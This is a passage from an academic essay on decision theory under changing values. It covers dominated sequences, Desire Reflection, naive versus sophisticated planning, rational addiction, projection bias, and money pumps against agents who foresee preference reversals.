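Paying to avoid the change doesn't protect the nobleman from a dominated sequence. Suppose he pays 100 to escape the post and then signs the contract. His result is 30 − 100 = −70 by the leftist values he keeps, and −130 − 100 = −230 by the rightist values he would have acquired. If he had taken the post, paid nothing and donated neither time, his result would have been 0 by both sets of values. The same is true of any payment between 30 and 130. The official who makes the appointment could collect the payment by threatening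 to appoint him.

A payment below 30 leaves the nobleman above 0 by his leftist values, so donating neither time is no longer better by both standards. But he would still have done better by both if he had taken the post, signed the contract and then held back at 60, which would have had the same political result without the payment. This plan is harder for the older man to carry out, because he would have to leave the left-wing donation unanswered and accept −130 by his own values. By donating neither time, he would give up only the 30 he could have gained.

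The nobleman does no better when someone offers him money to take the post. If the offer is 100, he turns it down and ends up with 30 by his leftist values, although he could have taken the 100 and donated neither time. If the offer is 140, he accepts, spends 100 on two donations that cancel out, and keeps 40. He profits by both sets of values, but the sequence is dominated because he could have kept all 140.

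The price of 130 depends on the nobleman judging everything by his present values. Weirich, in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, argues that maximizing expected utility is not enough for decisions like this, where carrying out an option changes the beliefs and desires that determine how good the options are. Suppose the nobleman judged each possible life by the values he would have in it. His life would be worth 30 by leftist values if he refused the post and gave only to the left, and 30 by rightist values if he took the post and gave only to the right. If the two 30s are comparable, he would then have no reason to pay to avoid the change.

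### Should present values match expected later values?

A counterpart of Reflection for values would require the value an agent now places on an outcome to equal the probability-weighted average of the values it might later place on that outcome.

A nobleman who obeyed this principle would not waste his inheritance. If he thought he was equally likely to be a fervent leftist or a fervent rightist at 60, the effect of a left-wing donation would be worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 80 = 0 to him now, so he would not spend 50 on it. At 60 he would give to whichever side he then favoured.

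But Hedden's nobleman is certain to become a rightist, so the principle requires him to be one already. This is much like requiring someone about to take LSQ to believe now that they can fly. The nobleman could accept this if he thought his older self would know something about politics that he doesn't, but if he thinks age and property will only change what he wants, his prediction gives him no reason to want those things now.

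### Arntzenius's Desire Reflection

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a principle that is easy to confuse with this one. His Desire Reflection requires that the desirability of any proposition X to an agent now equal the desirability that the agent expects X to have for it later:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Desire Reflection can fail even when the agent's values stay the same, because the desirability of X, which may be an action or an event, depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its values. Reflection for values concerns only what the agent wants for its own sake.

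Arntzenius allows tastes to change. Someone may prefer bananas to oranges today and know that tomorrow they will prefer oranges. But they should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if they know that tomorrow morning they will want an orange for that same lunch. The nobleman violates this requirement because his two selves disagree about the same donations. Arntzenius takes no position on whether we can compare the strength of desires at different times, so he asks only that some permissible choice of scale make the equation true. No choice of scale helps the nobleman, because rescaling can't change how he ranks outcomes, and that ranking is certain to reverse.

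Arntzenius supports Desire Reflection with a money pump much like the art dealer's. A customer pays 10 cents to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, then pays another 10 cents the next day to change it back. Arntzenius admits that the customer can foresee this and decline the first switch, but he still finds such foreseeable reversals deeply worrying, just as he finds cyclic preferences worrying.

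Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, which says that an agent should not come to violate Desire Reflection merely by updating on evidence. If a friend who started with the same beliefs and values as you has since learned something they can't tell you, you should listen to their advice. Arntzenius thinks you should defer in the same way to a future self who differs from you only in being better informed. This argument doesn't apply to the nobleman's older self, because he has different values.

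Arntzenius uses the weaker principle against evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has predicted that she will take only A, and otherwise it is empty. The expected amount is $9 if she takes A alone and $2 if she takes both, so under evidential decision theory she should take A alone. Suppose she will later see what was in the boxes while still unsure which option she chose. Whatever she sees, she will then prefer to have taken both, because the two boxes together always hold $1 more than A. Causal decision theory ranks actions only by what they would bring about, so under it Mary should take both boxes from the start, which satisfies the weaker principle here. Arntzenius finds this theory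 unsatisfactory too, because its recommendations can be unstable in other cases, and he develops a new theory to replace both.

*Desire Reflection*, Schwarz's reply to Arntzenius, shows that an ordinary lottery can produce the same pattern. Mary can buy a ticket for $1 that has a 50 percent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, she still has a 0.0001 chance of winning through an administrative error. She should obviously buy it. Later she forgets whether she did, and learns whether she has won. Whether she has won or lost, she now has $1 more if she didn't buy the ticket ($1,000 instead of $999, or $0 instead of −$1). So she buys the ticket knowing that she will later hope she didn't, and there is nothing wrong with her reasoning or her values.

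Mary's desires violate Arntzenius's equation by a wide margin. Not buying the ticket is worth about 10 cents to her now, because she would almost certainly win nothing. But if she is confident that she will buy it, she thinks there is an even chance she will learn that she has won, so she expects to value not having bought it at about $500 on average. The values differ because the first is based on her chance of winning if she doesn't buy, and the second on her overall chance of winning.

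Schwarz's *Preference Reflection* reports another counterexample, from Arif Ahmed, which involves Simpson's paradox. In Simpson's paradox, one option does worse than another within every group but better overall. Mary's lottery also has this form, because buyers do worse than non-buyers among both winners and losers but are far more likely to win.

One could reply on Arntzenius's behalf that news of a win arrives too late for a friend to use it to advise Mary before she chose. When chance affects the outcome, Arntzenius shows only that causal decision theory satisfies the weaker principle for information the agent could get before acting.

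Schwarz also thinks that a conditional principle, closer to van Fraassen's own, still holds. An agent should now give X a desirability of x, on the supposition that it will later give X that desirability. Mary satisfies this principle. She will later value not having bought a ticket at $1,000 only if she has won, and winning without buying a ticket is already worth $1,000 to her. Schwarz derives the principle from Reflection for beliefs, assuming that the agent's desires will change only in response to evidence and not because of a knock on the head.

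Ahmed argues that advice from a better-informed friend can mislead too. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle. He values his life much more than drink, and armour would greatly improve his chances, so he should buy it. Suppose a time traveller then tells him whether he will survive. According to Ahmed, he should now buy drink whatever he hears, because armour is wasted on someone who is sure to die and on someone who is sure to live. If so, the principle that you should prefer whatever you would prefer no matter what you learned is false. Schwarz objects that a soldier who learns that he will die and decides against armour should expect to die from an attack that armour would probably have stopped, so he can't be content with his decision. Schwarz thinks Ahmed's case will convince only people who would already take one box in Mary's first problem. He accepts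 that the principle fails if preferring an option means regarding it as better news, but not if it means regarding it as the better choice.

Mary and the soldier want the same things throughout. Their cases count against Desire Reflection, or against particular versions of it, but they leave open whether an agent's values should match the ones it expects to have.

### One correct set of values

The case for matching them would be much stronger if values could be right or wrong. Pettigrew examines the view of people he calls objectivists, who think that there is one correct set of values and that what a person values at any time is their best estimate of it. On their account, a foreseen change of values is a foreseen change of belief about what is valuable, so Reflection applies to it directly.

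Pettigrew illustrates this with Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She thinks the correct value of a soldier's life is equally likely to be 9 or 1, and that a civilian's life has a value of 5. Her estimate for soldiering is also 5, so she is indifferent. She expects that by 30 she will be 90 percent confident in one of the two values for soldiering, but she can't tell which. Her estimate will be either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. These average 5, so it makes no difference whether she decides by her present values or by the average of her possible later ones.

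Pettigrew proves that this is true in general if the person satisfies Reflection and believes that, given what they do, which values are correct is independent of what the rest of the world is like.

Fernando, who is considering the pension pledge, doesn't meet the first condition, because he knows which way his values will change. Pettigrew compares him to someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms, a case much like LSQ. Reflection might apply only to later opinions that are rational and rationally reached. If Fernando thinks his later opinions will be irrational, he can ignore them and sign the pledge.

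Pettigrew argues that even this weaker rule fails, using the example of Fernando's partner, Franklin. Franklin now ranks giving to health charities above giving to education charities, and knows that by retirement he will reverse this ranking. Unlike Fernando, he thinks that both rankings are reasonable and that the change from one to the other will be reasonable too. The same can happen with ordinary beliefs. If the evidence about a stock market crash permits any credence from 0.44 to 0.47, someone may drift from 0.45 to 0.46 without learning anything. They could know in advance that this will happen and still have no obligation to move to 0.46 now.

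An objectivist can instead treat a later opinion as evidence and give it whatever weight it deserves. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people judge a series of hypotheses. Each time, nine reach the right answer and one doesn't, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. If you are one of the ten, you should be 90 percent confident in your own conclusion. If you ask another member at random and they disagree, your confidence should fall to 50 percent. If they agree, it should rise to 100 percent, higher than either of you had alone. Franklin could treat his older self's opinion in the same way, and might then keep his ranking, reverse it or compromise.

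If the nobleman were an objectivist, he would have to decide what kind of evidence his conversion provides. If he expects to learn that the right was correct, he should change his mind now and not sign the contract. If he expects wealth to corrupt his judgement, he should keep his opinion, and he will then sign for the same reason as before and still lose 100. The existence of correct values would therefore not protect an agent that expects to stop recognising them.

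Philosophers also disagree about whether desires can be estimates of value. Many think David Lewis proved that standard decision theory rules out the thesis that rational people desire things exactly as much as they expect them to be good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis's proof depends on a condition that conflicts with the decision theory he assumed. However, the paper also refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness.

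Pettigrew rejects objectivism because it requires too many facts about value. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. But he finds it extremely implausible that there is also a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and about exactly how much better, as objectivism requires.

Pettigrew also explains why choosing whose values to use is harder than choosing whose beliefs to use. Suppose you must decide for a group whose members all want the same things but believe different things. If you treat their opinions as evidence and then act on your own updated beliefs, nobody can complain of unfairness, because everyone was aiming at the truth. But if the members want different things and there are no correct values to aim at, learning what they want and then acting on your own values is unfair to them. He thinks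 the same is true of a person's past and future selves. On this view, the nobleman's older self could fairly complain that the contract ignored his values, although by those values he lost no more through the contract than the young man lost through his own donation.

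## Myopic, naive and sophisticated planning for changing tastes

Hedden's nobleman foresaw his conversion and planned for it, but he still lost 100 because nothing he did at 20 could prevent the second donation. Planning helps more when an agent can avoid the later offer. Suppose the art dealer again makes the sculpture's owner the same two offers, but at a higher fee. The agent can swap the sculpture for the painting today for 5, and if it does, it can swap back tomorrow for another 5. As before, it values the painting at 10 and the sculpture at 4 today, and tomorrow these values will be reversed.

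The agent could approach these offers in three ways:

- A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last.
- A naive agent compares whole plans by its present values and starts on the best one, without asking whether it will later carry it out. At the next choice it does the same again, using the values it then has.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best present option given those predictions. It does this by backward induction.

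| Method | What the agent compares today | What it does tomorrow | What it ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Painting less 5 (worth 5) and sculpture (4) | Swaps back (0 against −1) | Sculpture, less 10 |
| Naive | Swapping and keeping the painting (5), refusing (4) and swapping twice (−6) | Drops its plan and swaps back (0 against −1) | Sculpture, less 10 |
| Sophisticated | Swapping twice (−6) and refusing (4) | Has no offer to consider | Sculpture |

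The myopic and naive agents end up 10 worse off than if they had refused, judged by their values on either day. The sophisticated agent sends the dealer away, as it would have at a fee of 3.

Myopic and naive agents behave differently when an early choice is useful only if a particular later choice follows. Suppose the agent must pay 1 today to reserve the painting, and can collect it tomorrow by handing over the sculpture and another 2. A myopic agent refuses because it sees only that it would pay 1 and get nothing today. A naive agent pays because it plans to collect the painting, which would leave it with a gain of 10 − 3 = 7 by today's values. Tomorrow it prefers to keep the sculpture, so it has wasted the 1. A sophisticated agent foresees this and refuses. An agent that looks ahead but wrongly assumes it will keep to its plan can therefore do worse than one that doesn't look ahead. Many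 economists nevertheless use "myopic" and "naive" for the same method, as Lotito does in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*.

### Strotz's consumer

These methods come from economists' work on saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who must spread a fixed stock of goods over a period of time. At time τ, the consumer values a path of consumption C at

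Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt

Here u is the utility of what the consumer consumes at time t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present, so the weight on a given date can change as that date approaches. Strotz showed that the consumer is sure to keep to the original plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so that the weight changes by the same proportion with each day of delay. Someone with these weights compares 1957 with 1958 in the same way in 1956 as in 1957.

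Suppose someone has 120 units to consume over three days. Each day's utility is the logarithm of that day's consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount of utility. On any day, they give that day a weight of 1 and each later day a weight of 1/2. On the first day, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to these weights, into 60, 30 and 30. But on the second day, that day has a weight of 1 and the last day still has 1/2, so they now want to split the remaining 60 into 40 and 20 instead. A naive consumer therefore consumes 60, 40 and 20. Strotz called such people spendthrifts.

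The consumer enjoys the same things throughout, but cares more about each day once it arrives. Strotz describes someone in this position as "a different person with a new discount function". Much of the economic literature is about changes of this kind. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists talk about changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, for example by procrastinating. The methods work the same way for a change in what someone wants for its own sake, because they require only that the agent ranks the same outcomes differently at different times.

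Strotz thought that a consumer who foresaw the problem could either precommit or follow what he called consistent planning, which meant looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". He precommitted himself when he chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. In 1968, Robert Pollak clarified these ideas by comparing a naive consumer, who makes a new plan at every date, with a sophisticated one, who plans consistently. In 1976, Peter Hammond extended the analysis from consumption to decision trees in general. According to Lotito, Hammond set aside the distinction between tastes that change by themselves and tastes that the agent's choices change, because he thought the essential problem was that preferences reverse.

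### The potential addict

In Hammond's best-known example, the agent causes the reversal. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. If they refuse, they abstain for good. If they try it, they must later choose between stopping while it is still harmless and carrying on as an addict. They initially rank harmless use first, abstaining second and addiction last. But they are certain that trying the drug will make them an addict, and an addict prefers carrying on to stopping.

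A naive agent picks the plan it now ranks highest, which is to try the drug and then stop. At the second choice its preference has reversed, so it carries on and ends up with the outcome it originally ranked last. A sophisticated agent first predicts what it would do at the second choice. Because it expects to carry on, it rules out harmless use, compares addiction with abstaining, and chooses to abstain.

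Neither agent gets the outcome it first ranked best, although nothing outside the agent prevents it from doing so. Lotito points out that a resolute agent, which sticks to its plan even when it no longer wants to, would get that outcome.

Unlike the owner of the sculpture, the sophisticated potential addict abstains and so never acquires an addict's preferences. The agent uses those preferences only to predict what an addict would do, and judges the predicted result by its present values.

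Whether the naive agent's choices form a dominated sequence depends on how an addict would rank never having started, which the example leaves open. Suppose the agent at first values harmless use at 10, abstaining at 6 and addiction at 0, while an addict values continuing at 8 and stopping at 2. If an addict would value never having started at 9, then addiction is worse than abstaining by both sets of values, and the sequence is dominated. If an addict would value it at only 3, addiction is worse than abstaining by the original values but better by the later ones.

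A supplier can change this by charging for the drug. An addict will pay up to 6 to carry on instead of stopping. If the supplier charges 5.5, the addict pays and is left with 2.5. Never having started is now better by both sets of values, since it was worth 6 to the agent at the outset and is worth 3 to the addict. The supplier can set such a price whenever an addict would rather never have started than stop now, which seems likely for any drug that is painful to give up. If an addict would rather stop than never have started, no price they would pay could make never starting better by both sets of values.

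The naive agent in this example knows that the drug is addictive. Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026) compares the potential addict with the sailors in Homer's story of the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. The naive sailors think they are choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a long detour. A sophisticated sailor knows that anyone who takes the short route must then choose whether to sail on or stay and listen, and that nobody has ever sailed on. The naive sailors die because they don't know about the Sirens, so their deaths are not evidence of bad planning. The naive potential addict has the same information as the sophisticated one but doesn't use it, so only the addict's loss could count as exploitation.

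### When foresight makes no difference

Naive and sophisticated agents sometimes do the same thing. In the three-day example, a sophisticated consumer would prefer to divide what remains after today equally between the last two days, but knows that tomorrow they will consume two thirds of it. With logarithmic utility, this unwanted division lowers total utility by the same amount however much they leave, so they still consume 60 today. They then consume 40 and 20, as the naive consumer does. Pollak proved in 1968 that with logarithmic utility naive and sophisticated consumers always save the same amount, whatever weights they give to later dates.

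Someone whose tastes never changed would also consume 60, 40 and 20 if they gave the three days fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call a plan effectively consistent when naive choice, sophisticated choice and maximizing a single unchanging utility function all lead to it, whatever the prices and the person's income.

Selden and Wei show that this can happen without logarithmic utility, even when tastes change a great deal. In one of their examples, the consumer's utility in the first period is

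(c₁c₂)^(1/4) + (c₁c₃)^(1/2)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts consumed in each period. In the second period, the consumer gives equal importance to the two that remain. With 120 units and equal prices, a naive consumer takes 60 in the first period and plans to take about 1.5 in the second and 58.5 in the third. They then change their mind and take 30 in each. A sophisticated consumer foresees all of this and also takes 60, 30 and 30. Because c₁ multiplies both later amounts, the best choice of c₁ is the same however the consumer divides the rest.

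More generally, suppose the consumer's utility is f₁(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) in the first period and f₂(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) in the second. f₁ and f₂ can represent quite different tastes, but first-period consumption must affect the value of both later amounts through the same factor g(c₁). Under standard assumptions about these functions, naive and sophisticated consumers then behave like someone who had the utility function f₂(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) all along.

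People with changing tastes are generally vulnerable to money pumps, but Selden and Wei conclude that someone with effectively consistent preferences cannot be led to impoverish themselves in a market. This conclusion does not extend to trade with a single dealer. Suppose the consumer in the three-day example has had today's 60 units, will receive fixed deliveries of 40 tomorrow and 20 the day after, and can exchange them only with one dealer. Today they give both days the same weight, so they prefer 29 and 29 to 40 and 20. Tomorrow they will give the last day half the weight, so they will prefer 38 and 19 to 29 and 29. A naive consumer accepts both exchanges and ends up with less on each day than the original deliveries. A sophisticated consumer refuses the first exchange.

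If the naive consumer could use a market to move goods freely between the two days, they could plan for 30 and 30 without the dealer's help and would have no reason to accept 29 and 29.

A sophisticated consumer can save more or less than a naive one. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, study utility functions of the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a higher θ means the consumer is less willing to accept uneven consumption over time. Logarithmic utility is the case where θ = 1. They prove that the sophisticated consumer saves a larger share of their wealth when θ is above 1 and a smaller share when it is below 1, however the consumer discounts the future. When θ is not 1, the two save the same share only in the last two periods of life or when the consumer's plans are consistent anyway.

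In the three-day example with θ = 1/2, a naive consumer takes 80 of the 120 units on the first day and a sophisticated one takes about 83. The sophisticated consumer foresees that they will divide their savings badly. The bad division makes each unit saved less useful, which is a reason to save less, but it also leaves the later days worse provided for, which is a reason to save more. The first effect is stronger when θ is below 1, so someone who expects to overspend tomorrow may spend more today. Groneck and colleagues also find that this result does not hold when the consumer has risky wages or can't borrow freely.

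### Rational addiction

Not everyone who models addiction thinks that addicts reverse their plans. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a consumer whose utility at any moment depends on how much of an addictive good they consume (c), how much of everything else they consume (y), and a stock of past consumption of the addictive good (S). The stock grows with each use and fades over time. At the start of a life of length T, the consumer chooses the plan that gives the highest value of

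U = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−σt) u(y(t), c(t), S(t)) dt

subject to a lifetime budget. Because the discount rate σ is constant, this is the special case in which Strotz's consumer keeps to the original plan.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead them to consume more of it later. This happens only if past use makes further use more attractive by enough to outweigh its rising cost, which includes both the price and the harm that each use will do to the person's later wellbeing and earnings. If the effect is strong enough, there is a threshold level of past use below which a person drifts towards giving up and above which they consume more and more. A stressful event such as a divorce can push someone over the threshold. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why people tend to use cigarettes or cocaine either heavily or not at all, and why they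 often quit strong addictions abruptly.

The rational addict's desires change, but their utility function already allows for this. Thirst similarly makes water more attractive without changing what a person fundamentally wants. If the rational addict will prefer continuing to stopping once they have tried the drug, they already have that preference before they try it, so they never start out intending to stop and then fail to. They try the drug only if they would rather be an addict than abstain, taking all the drawbacks into account. A supplier who knows no more than the addict does can't lead them into a dominated sequence, because the addict compares all the available sequences by one standard and keeps to their choice.

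Becker and Murphy require little of a rational person beyond consistent planning over time. Their consumer can discount the future so steeply that later harm hardly counts. Such a person may ruin their health just as a myopic agent would, but knowingly, and their later self will agree that the plan was best by the standard they share.

### How well people foresee their tastes

It is hard to tell from people's behaviour which of these descriptions fits them. Smokers cut back before a rise in cigarette prices if they know it is coming. This shows that they are not simply myopic, but not that they have a single lifetime utility function, since a smoker whose tastes change can also care about future prices.

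Some drinkers take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink alcohol. A rational addict in Becker and Murphy's model would have no reason to take it, because they never expect to make a choice they now oppose. A naive drinker who plans to stop wouldn't see the need for it either. The drinkers who take it seem to be sophisticated, since they expect their preferences to change and want to limit what they can do when that happens.

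Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, offer a different explanation for behaviour of this kind. Suppose someone puts their savings into an account they can't draw on. In Strotz's model, they do this because they will later want to spend money that they now want to save. But they could instead have one unchanging ranking, in which saving with the money out of reach is best, having it within reach and spending it is second, and having it within reach and resisting the temptation is worst. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that no finite set of observed choices can distinguish Strotz's model from a model of temptation like this one.

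They also propose a test for sophistication. Removing an option that a sophisticated person wouldn't later choose shouldn't change what they do now. If stopping became impossible, the sophisticated potential addict would still abstain. The naive one would switch from trying the drug to abstaining, because they would only have tried it expecting to stop in time. People who give weight to options they will never use are therefore behaving naively.

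Experiments on people's forecasts of their own tastes suggest that most people are somewhere between naive and sophisticated. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) argues that people usually know in which direction their tastes will move but underestimate how far. The paper calls this projection bias, because people project their current tastes onto their future selves.

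Part of their evidence comes from Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, in which office workers chose a snack a week in advance. Some workers chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The experimenters also varied whether the snack would arrive when the workers would be hungry or full.

| | Snack to arrive when hungry | Snack to arrive when full |
|---|---|---|
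| Chose while hungry | 78% chose an unhealthy snack | 56% |
| Chose while full | 42% | 26% |

Workers who had just eaten expected hunger to make some difference, since more of them chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be hungry than for a time when they would be full. But far fewer of them chose an unhealthy snack for a hungry time than workers who were already hungry. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that inexperience can't easily explain this, because people go from hungry to full every day.

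People tend to value an object more once they own it. In another experiment, George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler tested whether people predict this change in their tastes. They showed students a coffee mug and asked them to imagine owning it and predict the lowest price at which they would sell it. At Carnegie Mellon University, 14 students predicted $3.73 on average but asked for $5.40 once they had the mug. At the University of Pittsburgh, 22 students predicted $3.27 and then asked for $4.56. The groups were small, and the students had nothing to gain from predicting accurately. However, the same pattern appeared in a second study, in which participants had a 50 percent chance of receiving a mug and the price they stated would apply if they did.

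The evidence on slow changes, which are more like the nobleman's conversion, is weaker. Loewenstein and Shane Frederick asked some people how changes over the next decade, such as a rise in income or a gain in weight, would affect their wellbeing, and asked others how similar changes had affected theirs over the last decade. The first group expected larger effects than the second group reported. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that studies like this depend on self-reports and often compare one group's forecasts with another's experiences.

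Even a small projection bias can undo the benefits of sophisticated planning. Suppose the owner of the sculpture plans by backward induction, but its forecast of tomorrow's tastes is a tenth of the way back towards today's. It expects to value the sculpture at 9.4 and the painting at 4.6. The difference of 4.8 is less than the dealer's fee of 5, so it accepts the first offer, expecting to keep the painting. Tomorrow the real difference is 6, and it pays the dealer to swap back. If the dealer charged 3 each time, the agent would make this mistake only if its forecast were at least a quarter of the way back towards today's tastes. The dealer therefore has more success with high fees than with low ones against an agent that slightly misjudges its future tastes.

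Loewenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to addiction. They think people who try a drug underestimate how much it will harm them and how much they will come to want it, so too many become addicted. When addicts have little craving, they underestimate how strong it will be later and make unrealistic attempts to quit. When the craving is strong, they overestimate how long it will last and don't try to quit.

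People make similar mistakes with their own money. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed three years of attendance records for 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, which works out at over $17 a visit. Buying ten-visit passes at $10 a visit instead would have saved them about $600 on average over their membership.

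A sophisticated person might choose the flat fee because it makes each extra visit free and so encourages them to go. But this doesn't explain another of DellaVigna and Malmendier's findings. Members on monthly contracts paid extra for the right to cancel in any month, yet they were 17 percent more likely than those on annual contracts to still be members after a year. They seem to have overestimated their chances of using the option they paid for, like the naive agent that paid 1 to reserve the painting. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency.

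A health club that has watched thousands of people join and stop coming probably knows more about a new member's future attendance than the member does. So much of its profit from new members may come from their lack of information, which is not exploitation by the strict standard. The club has a weaker defense when someone who has stayed home for several months renews because they expect to start going next week.

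## Whether foresight, commitment or resolve prevents exploitation

The sophisticated agent that owned the sculpture sent the art dealer away because it foresaw that his first offer would lead to his second. But the dealer can also announce an offer in advance and charge the agent to withhold it, and then the agent pays because of its foresight. Elga and Gustafsson prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a scheme of this kind works against any sophisticated agent that foresees a reversal in its preferences.

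### Paying to avoid a later choice

Elga and Gustafsson's proof is about people who dislike unknown odds. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Some people prefer a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the first urn is red to one that pays $100 if the ball from the second is red. They also prefer the first urn when the tickets pay for black.

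Suppose such a person will learn whether the two balls match before learning the colour of either. If the balls match, the two tickets for red win in the same cases, so neither is better. If they don't match, the second urn yields red exactly when the first yields black, so the choice is in effect between red and black from the first urn. If the person thinks those colours are equally likely, neither ticket is better. So they prefer the ticket for the first urn today, but know that this preference will disappear whatever they learn.

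Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal. An agent has one when it prefers X to Y now, but knows that it will find Y at least as good as X if it learns that some proposition E is true, and also if it learns that E is false. From there, the proof relies on the following assumptions:

- The agent can compare any two options, and if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. This is still true after it learns about E.
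- Its preferences over final outcomes never change.
- It always prefers an option to the same option with a penalty attached.
- If it prefers X to Y, some penalty is small enough that it still prefers X with the penalty to Y.
- It chooses rationally at every point that it can reach without first choosing irrationally.
- It knows all this about itself, knows the whole tree, and plans by sophisticated choice.

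Suppose the penalty is a penny. The agent starts with X minus a penny. It can pay a second penny and stop, leaving it with X minus two pennies. Otherwise, it learns whether E is true and then chooses whether to keep X minus a penny or swap it for Y.

Once the agent learns whether E is true, it finds Y at least as good as X, whatever the answer. It has X less a penny, which it finds worse than X, so it prefers Y and swaps. Declining to pay at the start therefore leads to Y. At the start the agent still prefers X less two pennies to Y, so it pays. But it could have kept X less a penny by paying nothing and then refusing to swap, so it has paid for something it could have had for free. The agent starts with X less a penny rather than X because it might otherwise be indifferent between X and Y after learning about E, and have no reason to swap.

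Critics of backward induction object that it requires too much self-trust. An agent using it must assume that it will choose rationally even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally, where it would have new evidence that it doesn't always choose rationally. Elga and Gustafsson avoid this assumption by arguing from a contradiction. Suppose that declining to pay is rational. Then the agent can reach both later choices without any irrational step, so it will choose rationally there and take Y. But an agent that foresees this prefers to pay, so declining isn't rational. The argument works because paying, the choice that backward induction recommends, ends the tree and leaves no later choices for the agent to predict.

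Naive and myopic agents are exploitable in a second decision tree. The agent starts with Y plus a small bonus but prefers X minus a penny. It can trade for X minus a penny, and after learning about E it can trade that for Y alone. A naive agent makes the first trade because it plans to stop there, and a myopic agent makes it because it doesn't consider later trades. Both then make the second trade and end up with Y but without the bonus. The art dealer's two offers worked the same way. A sophisticated agent would refuse the first trade, so an exploiter has to choose a tree that suits the way the agent plans.

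### From changes of evidence to changes of value

Elga and Gustafsson's agents want to win $100 throughout, and only their evidence changes. But much of the proof also works for an agent that changes what it wants.

Suppose the agent owns the painting. Today it values the painting at 10 and the sculpture at 4, but tomorrow those values will be reversed. The dealer will come tomorrow and offer to swap the sculpture for the painting at no charge. Today he offers to cancel that visit for a fee of 1.

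| What the agent does | What it ends with | Worth by today's values | Worth by tomorrow's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 to cancel the visit | Painting, less 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Pays nothing, refuses the swap | Painting | 10 | 4 |
| Pays nothing, accepts the swap | Sculpture | 4 | 10 |

The sophisticated agent knows that it would accept the swap tomorrow, so it compares 9 with 4 and pays the dealer to stay away. It ends up 1 worse off by both sets of values than if it had declined everything. The dealer could have charged anything up to 6.

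A myopic or naive agent does better here. The myopic agent sees no reason to pay to cancel an offer it isn't considering yet, and the naive agent expects to refuse the swap. Both pay nothing, accept the swap tomorrow and get the sculpture. That outcome is worse than keeping the painting by today's values but better by tomorrow's, so their choices are not dominated.

This agent will pay even if it isn't certain that its tastes will switch. If the chance is one in four, not paying is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 by today's values, so the agent prefers to pay and keep 9. At this price, it will pay whenever the chance is above one in six. It took a side bet to turn the nobleman's possible conversion into a certain loss, but this agent has already lost 1 by the time it finds out whether its tastes have changed.

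When values change, the proof needs one extra assumption, that the agent values a shared currency both before and after the change. Elga and Gustafsson do not need it because they hold preferences over outcomes fixed, so a penalty that is bad today is also bad tomorrow. If the agent were going to take a vow of poverty overnight, the payment of 1 would not be part of a dominated sequence.

### Exploiters who keep coming back

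In most money pumps, a single refusal ends the trading, but Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes an exploiter who renews any offer the agent refuses. The exploiter could be Gustafsson's dean, dealing with a professor who holds contract A, prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, and would pay $20 for each exchange.

Suppose first that the dean will make up to three offers and will stop if the professor refuses one. If the professor reaches the third offer, he will exchange B for A. He therefore expects that exchanging C for B would bring him back to A with $60 less, so he prefers to stop at C. He makes only the first exchange, paying $20 for C. He prefers this to keeping A, so he can't complain of exploitation.

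Now suppose there will be three meetings, and if the professor refuses an offer, the dean will repeat it at the next one. The professor's outcome depends only on how many exchanges he makes. With none he keeps A, with one he has C less $20, with two B less $40, and with three A less $60. He prefers each outcome to the one before it, so at the last meeting he will exchange whatever he holds. Refusing at the second meeting would therefore mean one exchange fewer in total, which he thinks worse, so he will exchange there too, and at the first meeting for the same reason. He foresees the whole series, but still pays $60 to end up with the contract he started with. Rabinowicz proves by induction that this happens with any number of contracts and rounds, provided that the payments are never large enough to reverse a preference.

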